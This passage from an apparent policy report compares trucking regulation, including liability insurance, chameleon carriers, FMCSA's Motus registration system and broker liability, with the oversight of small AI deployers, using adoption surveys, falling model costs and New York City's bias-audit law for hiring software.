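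This arithmetic assumes that a firm pays whenever it causes an accident, a rule called strict liability. In a typical American truck crash lawsuit, the victim has to show negligence. Shavell found that the problem is milder under that rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the chance of an accident is 3% with the old brakes and 2% with new ones, and that a court would count new brakes as proper care. With the old brakes, the firm and its insurer would expect to pay 0.03 × $850,000, or $25,500. With new brakes they would expect to pay nothing, so the brakes are worth their $20,000 cost. If the chance with the old brakes were only 2%, the expected payment would be $17,000 and they would keep the old brakes.

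An operator's liability then depends largely on what a court can find out after a crash. Worn brakes leave evidence, but it is harder to prove that a dispatcher pressed tired drivers to keep going. It may be harder still to show that the firm behind a clinic's AI scheduling agent tested it carelessly. That firm may also own little beyond some laptops and its code, so it could not pay the damages if the agent mishandled emergencies at fifty clinics.

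### What the insurer can see

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 in assets insures against $100,000 of harm, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A government can make insurance compulsory, as Congress did for interstate truckers in 1980.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that compulsory insurance can make people either more or less careful. For example, someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm would lose $1,000 on average without insurance. With $500,000 of cover, they would pay a $5,000 premium, which gives them a stronger reason to consider whether the activity is worth doing.

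Liability insurance can make people more or less careful, depending on whether the insurer can observe how careful they are. If it can, an insured person who reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, while an uninsured person who does the same saves $100 in expected losses. If it can't, the premium stays the same however the insured person behaves and the insurer pays for most of the harm, so that person has less reason to be careful than someone with no insurance. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for this reason.

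Like a regulator, an insurer struggles to tell careful small truckers from careless ones, because both rarely crash. But an insurer can inspect the truck or require a dashboard camera, and it loses money if it misjudges the risk. Shavell expected insurance to work best where the insurer can cheaply verify a safety device, and worst where safety depends on behaviour, such as how well a company trains its staff.

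### Is $750,000 enough?

Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since Congress chose $750,000, so it would take about $3 million to buy the same protection today. FMCSA began considering an increase in 2014 but dropped the idea in 2017, saying it did not have enough data to justify a new rule.

Most crashes cost far less than the $750,000 insurance minimum. Only about 3% of the truck and bus crashes that FMCSA counted in 2022 were fatal. A death or severe injury can easily lead to claims above the minimum, but in many of these crashes the truck driver was not at fault and the carrier would owe nothing. As a rough guess, the minimum is too low in no more than a few percent of crashes, though those are the ones that do the most harm.

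The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association opposes a higher insurance minimum. It argues that the current one covers nearly all crashes and that higher premiums would drive out small carriers without making the roads safer. Shavell's work gives this argument some support. A carrier that can't afford a large premium may still provide benefits that outweigh the harm it is expected to cause. The best requirement may therefore be well below the full cost of the worst accident. In the brakes example, $1.9 million of cover would be enough to make the brakes worth buying, but only if the insurer rewarded the firm for having them.

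However, a low insurance minimum leaves part of the risk with other people on the road. Someone who suffered $5 million of harm could collect at most $850,000 from the firm in the example. Compensation is the better argument for raising the minimum, because a higher one would certainly help such victims, while its effect on crashes depends on how well insurers can judge small carriers.

A government could also bar firms with few assets from the industry, but Shavell considered this too blunt. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage and still have expected losses of only $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who could comfortably pay the expected losses. Shavell's other remedies include safety regulation, prison for the worst offenders, and liability for richer companies connected with the firm.

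### Closing one company and opening another

Safety regulation also loses much of its effect if a firm can change its identity. FMCSA records a carrier's violations, fines and crashes under the USDOT number that identifies the company. An owner who wants to escape that record can stop using the number and apply for another under a new company name, sometimes with a relative as the official owner. The new company can keep the same trucks, drivers and yard.

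Until 2026, an applicant needed only an email address, a name and a physical address to register, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026). Federal fees are about $300.

On 8 August 2008 a bus carrying religious pilgrims fell off a bridge in Sherman, Texas, and 17 people died. A tyre on the front axle, where federal rules forbid retreads, was a retread and had lost its tread. GAO reported in 2009 that FMCSA had ordered the operator's previous company off the road two months before the crash. The new company had registered from the same addresses and was already carrying passengers without having given FMCSA proof of insurance.

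To find similar cases, GAO compared the roughly 220 bus companies that FMCSA ordered out of service in fiscal years 2007 and 2008 with newly registered companies. It counted a new company as a likely reincarnation if at least two details matched exactly, such as the owner's name, a phone number or a vehicle identification number. It found 20, about 9% of the companies that FMCSA had shut down. The true number was probably higher, because exact matching misses details with small changes in spelling.

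All 20 had ties to companies that FMCSA had fined for safety problems shortly before shutting them down. One Texas owner had registered a new company in a daughter's name six days before inspectors at the Mexican border caught the old one breaking five rules. FMCSA fined the old company $2,380 and shut it down about eight months later for not paying. In a California case, investigators found the old company's brochures on the new company's counter. Five of the 20 were still operating in May 2009, and two of those had satisfactory safety ratings, probably because the inspectors didn't know about their past. GAO managed to interview six of the owners, and none admitted to having changed companies to evade an order.

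GAO nevertheless believed that the firms had changed identity to avoid their fines and the corrections FMCSA had ordered. This is another problem with using higher fines to deter small firms. An owner who will change identity to avoid a fine of a few thousand dollars has even more reason to do so when the fine is larger.

### How GAO found 1,136 suspects

In 2012 GAO extended the search to all motor carriers. FMCSA had no count of chameleon carriers, because it would have had to investigate tens of thousands of applicants a year and then complete a legal process against some of them. GAO instead used registration data to find new applicants whose details matched those of an earlier carrier that had a motive for disappearing, such as a history of safety violations. Requiring a motive helps exclude innocent matches, such as two brothers who run separate firms from one yard.

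The number of suspect new applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. GAO found that 18% of them had been involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

This threefold gap probably exaggerates how dangerously the suspects drove. GAO counted firms with a severe crash, not crashes per mile, and the suspects probably drove more miles. A reincarnated carrier starts out with trucks, drivers and customers, while many real beginners have one truck and some never haul a load. GAO also didn't prove that any suspect was a chameleon. But a regulator deciding whom to investigate would do much better using this list than choosing new applicants at random.

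FMCSA's vetting programme covered only bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants in 2010. The safety audit for new entrants included questions about links to earlier carriers, but auditors had no guidance on how to interpret the answers. Investigators who found a chameleon still had to prove that the new company was really the old one. A 2010 decision by an FMCSA official had left it unclear whether state or federal law set the test, so investigators collected evidence for both.

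FMCSA adopted GAO's method and, in February 2016, extended vetting to all new applicants, according to GAO. More recent figures suggest narrower coverage. FMCSA (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter that its software screens about 19,000 applications a year for operating authority, the permission to haul goods or passengers for hire. The agency normally approves about 5,000 carriers a month, or 60,000 a year, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA's new authority counts fall to zero after Motus?* (2026). If both figures are right, the software screens less than a third of applicants.

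According to the same letter, FMCSA had investigated about 1,400 suspected reincarnations since January 2025 and denied authority to more than 600 of them. That is a high success rate for the cases it investigated, but the figures don't show how many chameleons got through.

### Does checking faces stop chameleon carriers?

The Department of Transportation launched a new registration system, Motus, on 19 May 2026. Applicants upload a government identity document and scan their faces, and an outside service checks that the business is real. About 800,000 existing registrants must also prove their identity when they first log in, according to *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system* (Cannon, 2026).

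Motus also replaces five or six separate databases, which should make it easier to notice that two carriers share an address or a manager. FMCSA plans to use it to screen every application for operating authority, and later to check changes to existing registrations. It expects this to raise the number of applicants screened from about 94,000 to 480,000 a year.

The old register needed cleaning up. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Unveils Motus to Modernize Carrier Registration* reports that FMCSA sent letters to 2.2 million registered users and could not deliver 18% of them. Some of the users it could not reach may have been frauds, and others may have gone out of business.

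Face scans make it harder for one person to repeatedly register companies under invented names, but they would do less to stop the Texas owner, whose daughter could have scanned her own face and uploaded her own documents.

FMCSA introduced face scans and document checks for new applicants before Motus. FreightWaves' *FMCSA crackdown on carrier fraud halves newly published authorities* cites figures from CarrierOK, a company that tracks registrations. The share of applications that got past the first stage fell from 60–65% to about 30% in April, when the checks became compulsory for everyone. Many impostors may have given up, but honest applicants may also have struggled with the technology, and one month of data isn't enough to tell how much each contributed to the drop.

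Motus itself did not visibly reduce the number of new carriers at first. FMCSA granted 4,337 new authorities between the launch and 9 June, according to Overdrive, slightly faster than its normal pace. Some of these may have come from applications left over from the old system.

The new system also shut out carriers that had done nothing wrong. *FMCSA cleaning up Motus mess one carrier at a time* (Dills, 2026) reports that in late August more than 1,200 carriers were suspended for lack of insurance although they had active policies on file. That is about twice the number of suspected chameleons FMCSA had turned away in the seventeen months to June. Jeffrey Crise, who runs two trucks, lost a month of work. Steven Lapp, who has run a one-truck firm for more than twenty years, missed two loads worth $2,500 in one morning because the services brokers use to check carriers listed him as unauthorised.

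These faults are probably temporary and came from insurance records rather than face scans, but they have also slowed other enforcement. Carriers must update their details every two years. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reports that FMCSA stopped enforcing this rule for updates due on or after 1 June while it stabilised the system.

Criminal charges can deter an owner who has no money to lose, but prosecutors rarely bring them. The Department of Transportation's watchdog referred 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in six months (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*), and those included falsified inspection records and fraudulent registrations as well as reincarnated companies. A bill before Congress offers a faster remedy, letting the Secretary of Transportation deactivate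 certain USDOT numbers immediately (FleetOwner, 2026, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*). That would help against carriers FMCSA has already identified, but after the Motus suspensions, small carriers have good reason to ask how quickly they could appeal.

### Buying a clean record

An owner with a bad record can also buy a company with a clean one. FreightWaves' *FMCSA: Stop buying and selling paper trucking companies* (2026) reports that old trucking companies with clean histories sell on websites and messaging apps for $5,000 to $10,000 or more. Some sellers include the company's email accounts, bank accounts and profiles on freight-matching sites, so that the buyer can pass for the firm that earned the record.

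Old companies are valuable because brokers, who arrange loads for businesses that need goods moved, distrust new ones. Some brokers' systems reject any carrier less than 90 days old.

The $10,000 price is low compared with what a careless owner can save. Moses and Savage estimated the savings at $8,000 a year per truck, so a firm with three trucks would recover the $10,000 in about five months.

In March 2026 FMCSA warned carriers not to buy, sell or lease a USDOT number except as part of a genuine corporate sale. It said it would deactivate any number traded improperly and revoke every registration tied to it, whatever the parties had intended. But someone can still legally buy the whole corporation, and if they update FMCSA's records, the number and its history stay with the company. The new owner can then replace the drivers and neglect the trucks, and brokers will still see the safety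 record from before the sale.

Motus can't stop this, because the buyer uses a real name and a real company. FMCSA could show the date of an ownership change on a carrier's public record, or treat the carrier as a new entrant again. Either would reduce the value of an old number, but would also penalise a driver who buys a well-run business from a retiring owner.

### Suing the broker

If a carrier can't pay, its victims may look for someone else who can. The US Supreme Court ruled on 14 May 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, that victims can sue a broker for carelessly choosing the carrier.

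Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The other driver worked for the motor carrier Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the load. Montgomery said that C.H. Robinson should have known better than to hire Caribe. FMCSA had given Caribe a "conditional" safety rating after allegedly finding problems with its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its maintenance and its crash rate.

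C.H. Robinson replied that federal law barred the claim. In 1994 Congress passed the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, which stops states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a motor carrier. Congress extended the Act to brokers a year later. It wanted to finish economic deregulation, because state rules were still holding back competition. But the Act has an exception that preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Appeals courts disagreed about whether the exception covered a lawsuit against a broker, which owns no trucks.

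In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a duty to choose a carrier with care is a duty "with respect to" motor vehicles. Justice Barrett's opinion gives that phrase its ordinary meaning of "concerning", and the duty concerns motor vehicles because the carrier's trucks will move the goods.

C.H. Robinson and the federal government objected that this reading would make the exception so broad that the rule would have no effect. Barrett answered that states still could not regulate prices or routes for reasons unrelated to safety. The company and the government also pointed out that a neighbouring provision, which bars states from regulating brokers' services within a state, has no safety exception. Barrett admitted that the reason for this difference was not obvious, but wrote that it was better to leave it unexplained than to rewrite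 the statute.

The Supreme Court sent the case back without finding C.H. Robinson negligent. The company had won in the lower court on the written pleadings, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* explains, so no court had yet tested Montgomery's allegations.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, agreed with the result but thought the case was closer than Barrett's opinion suggested. Hanson Bridgett (2026), a law firm that advises brokers on the ruling, finds two limits on brokers' liability in this concurrence. First, a broker that vets its carriers reasonably has not been negligent. Second, a victim must show proximate cause, a close enough link between the broker's choice and the crash. So a broker that ignored a carrier's poor maintenance record might still win if the crash had nothing to do with maintenance.

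### Will brokers choose safer carriers or just bigger ones?

Under Shavell's theory, holding an additional party liable reduces accidents to the extent that this party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A large broker has far more to lose than a one-truck carrier. The broker doesn't maintain the trucks or supervise the drivers, but it can refuse to hire a carrier. That refusal may matter more to a small firm than a fine it is unlikely to get.

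About 28,000 brokers arrange roughly a third of American freight, according to the Court. They choose a carrier every time they book a load, so they can check carriers far more often than FMCSA's investigators can. They can start with the obvious cases, the roughly 12,000 carriers with a conditional rating like Caribe's. A broker that hires one of these now needs a good reason.

But those are less than 2% of all carriers, and most carriers have no safety rating. A broker has to judge unrated carriers by their roadside scores, crash records and age, which are weak evidence about a small firm. The easiest way for a broker to look careful in court may be to reject any carrier that is new or has had few inspections. That would shut out many good small carriers and raise the price of an old company with a clean record.

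Brokers may turn away more small carriers than the risk justifies. There were about 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2022. If each cost $5 million, the expected harm from fatal crashes on a 1,000-mile trip would be about $80 for an average carrier and $160 for one with twice the average risk. A broker that had to pay for all of this harm would choose the safer carrier when two bids were similar, but would not pay hundreds of dollars more for it. In practice, brokers probably worry more about one ruinous verdict than about an average of $80, and they can easily drop small carriers with short records.

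Liability can also fail for brokers. A small broker may have no more money than the carriers it hires, so it too can be judgment-proof. If large brokers become choosier and charge more, some customers will move to small brokers that take more risks. Congress could also change the law, and Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers* suggests that brokers may ask it to.

Researchers could measure these effects by comparing brokers in different regions, because appeals courts used to disagree about such lawsuits. The court for the western states has allowed them since 2020, while the courts covering Illinois and Florida ruled them out in 2023. If liability makes brokers more careful, western brokers should have begun avoiding carriers with poor safety records sooner than brokers elsewhere. If it mainly shuts out small firms, western brokers should have dropped new and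 one-truck carriers whatever their records. Large brokers operate nationwide and may have used one policy everywhere, so the comparison would work best for smaller brokers that work mostly in one region.

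## How far has AI spread to small deployers, and do they follow the rules?

About a fifth of American businesses use AI, and most of those have fewer than 20 employees. Researchers know much less about whether small deployers follow the rules. The fullest compliance records come from a New York City law on hiring software, and they mostly cover large employers.

### Most businesses that use AI are small

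Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 32% among those with 100 to 249, and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to 9 August and shows a similar range, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

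Small firms are less likely to use AI, but there are so many of them that they still make up most deployers. About 90% of American employers have fewer than 20 workers. Suppose that the other 10% all used AI at the 37% rate of the largest firms. They would then account for this much of the national figure:

0.10 × 37% = 3.7 percentage points

That leaves 16.1 of the 19.8 points for firms with fewer than 20 workers, so they make up 81% of the businesses that use AI. Their true share is probably a little higher, because firms with 20 to 99 workers use AI less than the largest firms do.

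As in trucking, most operators are small, but they don't account for most of the activity. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special supplement to the Census survey, finds that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 and that these firms employed 32% of workers, so the average firm that uses AI has about twice as many employees as the average firm that doesn't. Among the firms using AI, 57% used it in no more than three business functions.

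AI use has also stopped growing quickly among small US firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it rose among firms with at least 20 employees, but the Census Bureau found no significant change among smaller ones.

At the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Longer trends are hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025, from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in "any business function". A plumber who used a chatbot to draft emails could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so some of the apparent doubling since early 2025 must come from the wording.

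European surveys show faster growth. About 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share in Germany rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. In Finland the share rose 17 percentage points in a year to 55%, and was 83% among enterprises with at least 100 employees, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

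*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that between 2021 and 2025, small and medium-sized firms also lagged behind large ones in AI adoption in every European country it examined. In 2024, 41% of large firms in the EU used AI, compared with 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small ones, according to Eurostat figures quoted in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026).

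The EU and German figures leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of European businesses. A clinic with three doctors and a few staff would probably be excluded. A firm that reports using AI may use it to book patients or only to edit a newsletter, so the surveys are a poor guide to how many deployers could hurt someone, though they are a fair guide to how many exist.

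### A cheap model makes human checking look expensive

The price of AI is falling so quickly that many small organisations can now afford it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

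The cost of reaching a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A scheduling agent may need several attempts at a task, and somebody still has to set it up and check its work.

The cost of that checking matters for safety. Suppose a clinic receives 25,000 messages a year, and each costs as much to process as one of those science questions. The clinic's yearly bill for the model would have fallen from $7,500 to $10. If a receptionist paid $30 an hour spends 30 seconds reviewing the agent's decision on each message, the review costs $6,250 a year, whatever the model costs. Human review would have risen from 45% of the total cost to more than 99%, so an owner who wanted to save much money would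 have to cut review.

Both OpenAI models in this example run on computers that the provider or a host controls, so falling prices don't by themselves prevent suppliers from seeing how their AI is used. Lower prices may just add customers to the same few services.

### Downloaded models are only months behind

The quality of open-weight models affects how many deployers could do without those services. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they lag behind closed models by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

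These gaps change daily. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that, so an average over a longer period is more informative. Epoch AI, the research group behind the price estimates, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

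The choice of test makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Even a ten-month lag would hardly matter to a clinic that only wants to book appointments.

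Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would take up about 1.1 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what an office computer has. A small firm that wants to use a model this large will nearly always rent it from a hosting company.

Much smaller models can run without any host. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. If that model started misclassifying a disease as drought damage, no supplier would know.

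A few companies still supply the most capable models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantial providers of closed models. It finds many more developers of open-weight models, but says adoption of those models is also "brutally concentrated". According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were all closed on 1 September 2026.

None of these figures shows how many small firms run a downloaded model on their own machines, or how many fine-tune one. Business surveys count all users together. Raschka's comparison shows what firms could download, which may be very different from what they do. A regulator would need those numbers before deciding how far to rely on providers and hosts.

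### What New York City asks of employers

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their websites and notify applicants. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people who apply for a job or a promotion. The law applies to employers of any size, and fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

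The audit compares how the tool treats different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is the impact ratio:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city law requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

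### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 a notice and 11 both. The results were similar among the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

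The law covers only employers that rely on the hiring software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. We therefore can't conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Two companies can use the same product and only one of them may need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and outsiders can't see how much weight its recruiters give to a score.

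An employer without a published audit may therefore have no such tool, use one only as a minor factor, be unaware of the law, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers named this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered:

| Share of employers covered | Number covered | Share of those that posted an audit |
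|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 10% | 39 | 46% |
| 5% | 20 | 92% |

Even this table is based on the assumption that all 18 employers with audits had to post them, but at least one added a disclaimer to its audit, claiming that its tool fell outside the law.

Some employers probably broke the law. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

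Hiding a bad audit can be rational. Employers had little reason to expect a fine from the city, which explains this better than the cost of a lawsuit does. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. A bad audit could also help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue for discrimination, and *Null Compliance* argues that such a case could cost much more than the city's fines. Those fines would reach at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, however, and the paper's example, a settlement by iTutorGroup, cost only $365,000.

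### One problem or seventeen?

The New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective" in findings published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems.

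The 17 are possible violations, and several may come from one company. All 32 companies had already published an audit, because the department took their names from lists researchers had compiled. The Comptroller's findings therefore cover only the quality of audits at employers that had made some effort to comply, and not employers that ignored the law.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found similar gaps. The law requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find that date for 86% of the audits. They found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tools by then.

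The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Rejected applicants would also struggle to recognise a violation, because they can't know how an employer used their score.

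*Null Compliance* attributes this passive approach to the law, saying it gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law lets the department look for violations without waiting for a complaint. The two accounts may partly be about different powers, since a department can read public websites even if it can't demand a company's internal records.

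The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, ask for demonstrations of the tools and monitor whether employers repeat their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. That may be reasonable on a limited budget, but it leaves the department with little basis for its view that violations are uncommon.

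### A posted audit may say little about the employer

Compliance with the New York law is also weak evidence that a tool is fair. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, 20 more women had applied without giving their sex. If the tool rejected all 20, counting them would lower the women's selection rate to 40 out of 120 and the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20, counting them would raise the ratio to 1.

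Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the people with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that those people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

The rules let auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports did. At least one auditor gave imaginary applicants random scores. Random scores will look fair to every group, but they don't show how the tool scores actual applicants.

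### Would small employers do worse?

The employers in these studies were mostly large or sought-after. The Cornell researchers drew their list from companies that had hired the university's graduates and from the country's top 100 internship providers, but did not report how many people each company employed. Gerchick and colleagues name JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington among the companies that posted audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

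So New York's experience can't show that small deployers comply less than large ones, but it shows that oversight can fail even without small deployers. The city had trouble overseeing companies with lawyers, personnel departments and well-known addresses, because the law let each employer decide for itself whether it was covered and the department waited for complaints.

It is unclear whether small employers are more or less likely than large ones to break the law. A restaurant owner is less likely than Pfizer to have heard of it and less able to afford an audit. But an owner who receives twelve applications will probably read them all, in which case any software may play too small a part in the hiring decision for the law to apply.

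Even a conscientious small employer would learn little from auditing its own hiring results. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of advancing, and 20 men and 20 women apply, there is a 46% chance that one sex's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's by luck alone. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the chance is practically zero. Like the crash record of a one-truck carrier, a small deployer's own record contains too few events to show whether a bad result came from the tool or from chance.

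The rules address this by letting employers that use the same tool pool their data. That makes sense for a small employer, because the vendor's other customers may have thousands of applicants in total. But the pooled result describes the tool's use across employers, and each employer may use it differently. One might reject everyone below a score of 80 and another everyone below 40, which could greatly change who gets an interview. Gerchick and colleagues note that an audit can satisfy the law with little or no data from the employer that posts it.

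They also noticed that different companies had posted audits with identical figures for tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI Consulting, where Timko and Schmidt work, had carried out all of these audits. Pooled data may be an innocent explanation for the match, but readers of the audits couldn't tell whether it was.

### Lighter rules for small deployers

New York gives small employers no special treatment. The EU's AI Act makes some concessions to smaller firms, mostly lower fines and simpler paperwork, but it doesn't excuse them from the basic duties of a deployer. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, must follow the provider's instructions, have a competent person oversee the system and keep its logs.

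A large company that fails in these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a clinic with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. A small firm can pay a fine of that size, but as in trucking, the fine will deter a careless owner only if the owner has a reasonable chance of getting caught.

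That chance depends on national authorities. Many EU governments missed the August 2025 deadline to name the bodies that would enforce the Act. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so there is no record yet of whether small European deployers comply with them. The delay gives authorities more time to prepare, but many firms will have built these systems into their work before any inspector asks about them.

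Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from having to write a risk-management policy and assess the system's impact. To qualify, a firm could not train the system on its own data, had to use it only for purposes the developer had disclosed, and had to pass on to consumers any impact assessment the developer had written. A small clinic that used a product as sold could have relied on its supplier's work.

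Colorado replaced that Act with SB 26-189 in May 2026, before it took effect. Published accounts disagree about whether the new law keeps an exemption for small businesses. If Colorado resembles the country as a whole, such an exemption would affect a large share of the state's deployers.

An exemption like the one in the 2024 Act has a sensible purpose, because a fixed amount of paperwork costs a firm of five people far more per head than a firm of five thousand. But it also leaves regulators with fewer documents to request after something goes wrong. If small deployers turned out to have more incidents than large ones, regulators would have less documentation from the firms with the worse record.

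### Why incident counts can't settle the question

Trucking researchers could compare small and large firms because they had data on both crashes and miles driven. For AI, the best-known public records are the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that collects reports of harm, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both depend heavily on news stories. An entry in the AI Incident Database describes what happened and names the alleged developer and deployer, as well as the people harmed. It doesn't routinely give the deployer's size, so comparing small deployers with large ones would require looking up each organisation.

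News coverage would distort that comparison, because journalists follow the leading AI companies closely and are more likely to report a mistake if a famous company made it. Suppose large deployers cause 1,000 harmful mistakes in a year and small ones cause 10,000. If journalists report 10% of the large deployers' mistakes and 0.1% of the small deployers' mistakes, the database will contain 100 incidents from large deployers and 10 from small ones. Large deployers would then appear to cause most of the harmful mistakes, even though they cause less than a tenth of them.

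Even with corrected incident counts, calculating an incident rate would require a measure of how much AI is used. The Census survey records whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks, but not how many decisions the AI made. A bank that used AI to screen a million loan applications and a shop that used it to write one advertisement would each count as one user. Dividing incidents by the number of firms would therefore make the bank look far more dangerous than the shop, even if the bank's system made fewer mistakes per decision.

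The trend in incident counts is just as hard to interpret. Reports could double because AI became less safe, because twice as many firms used it, or because more journalists covered it. The European surveys suggest that growth in use alone could explain a large increase, since the number of German firms using AI rose by about 40% in one year.

Small deployers also have incidents that nobody recognises. A truck crash leaves wreckage and usually a police report, but if the patient with chest pain has a heart attack while waiting for the appointment, the family may never learn that software chose the date. The clinic may not realise it either unless someone checks the messages.

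Integrators probably hold the most useful figures. A company that supplies the same scheduling agent to 500 clinics can count the messages at each one and see how often staff overrule the agent. If the clinics also reported what happened to their patients, the company could compare outcomes per thousand messages at small and large clinics.

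## Where does the comparison with transport fail?

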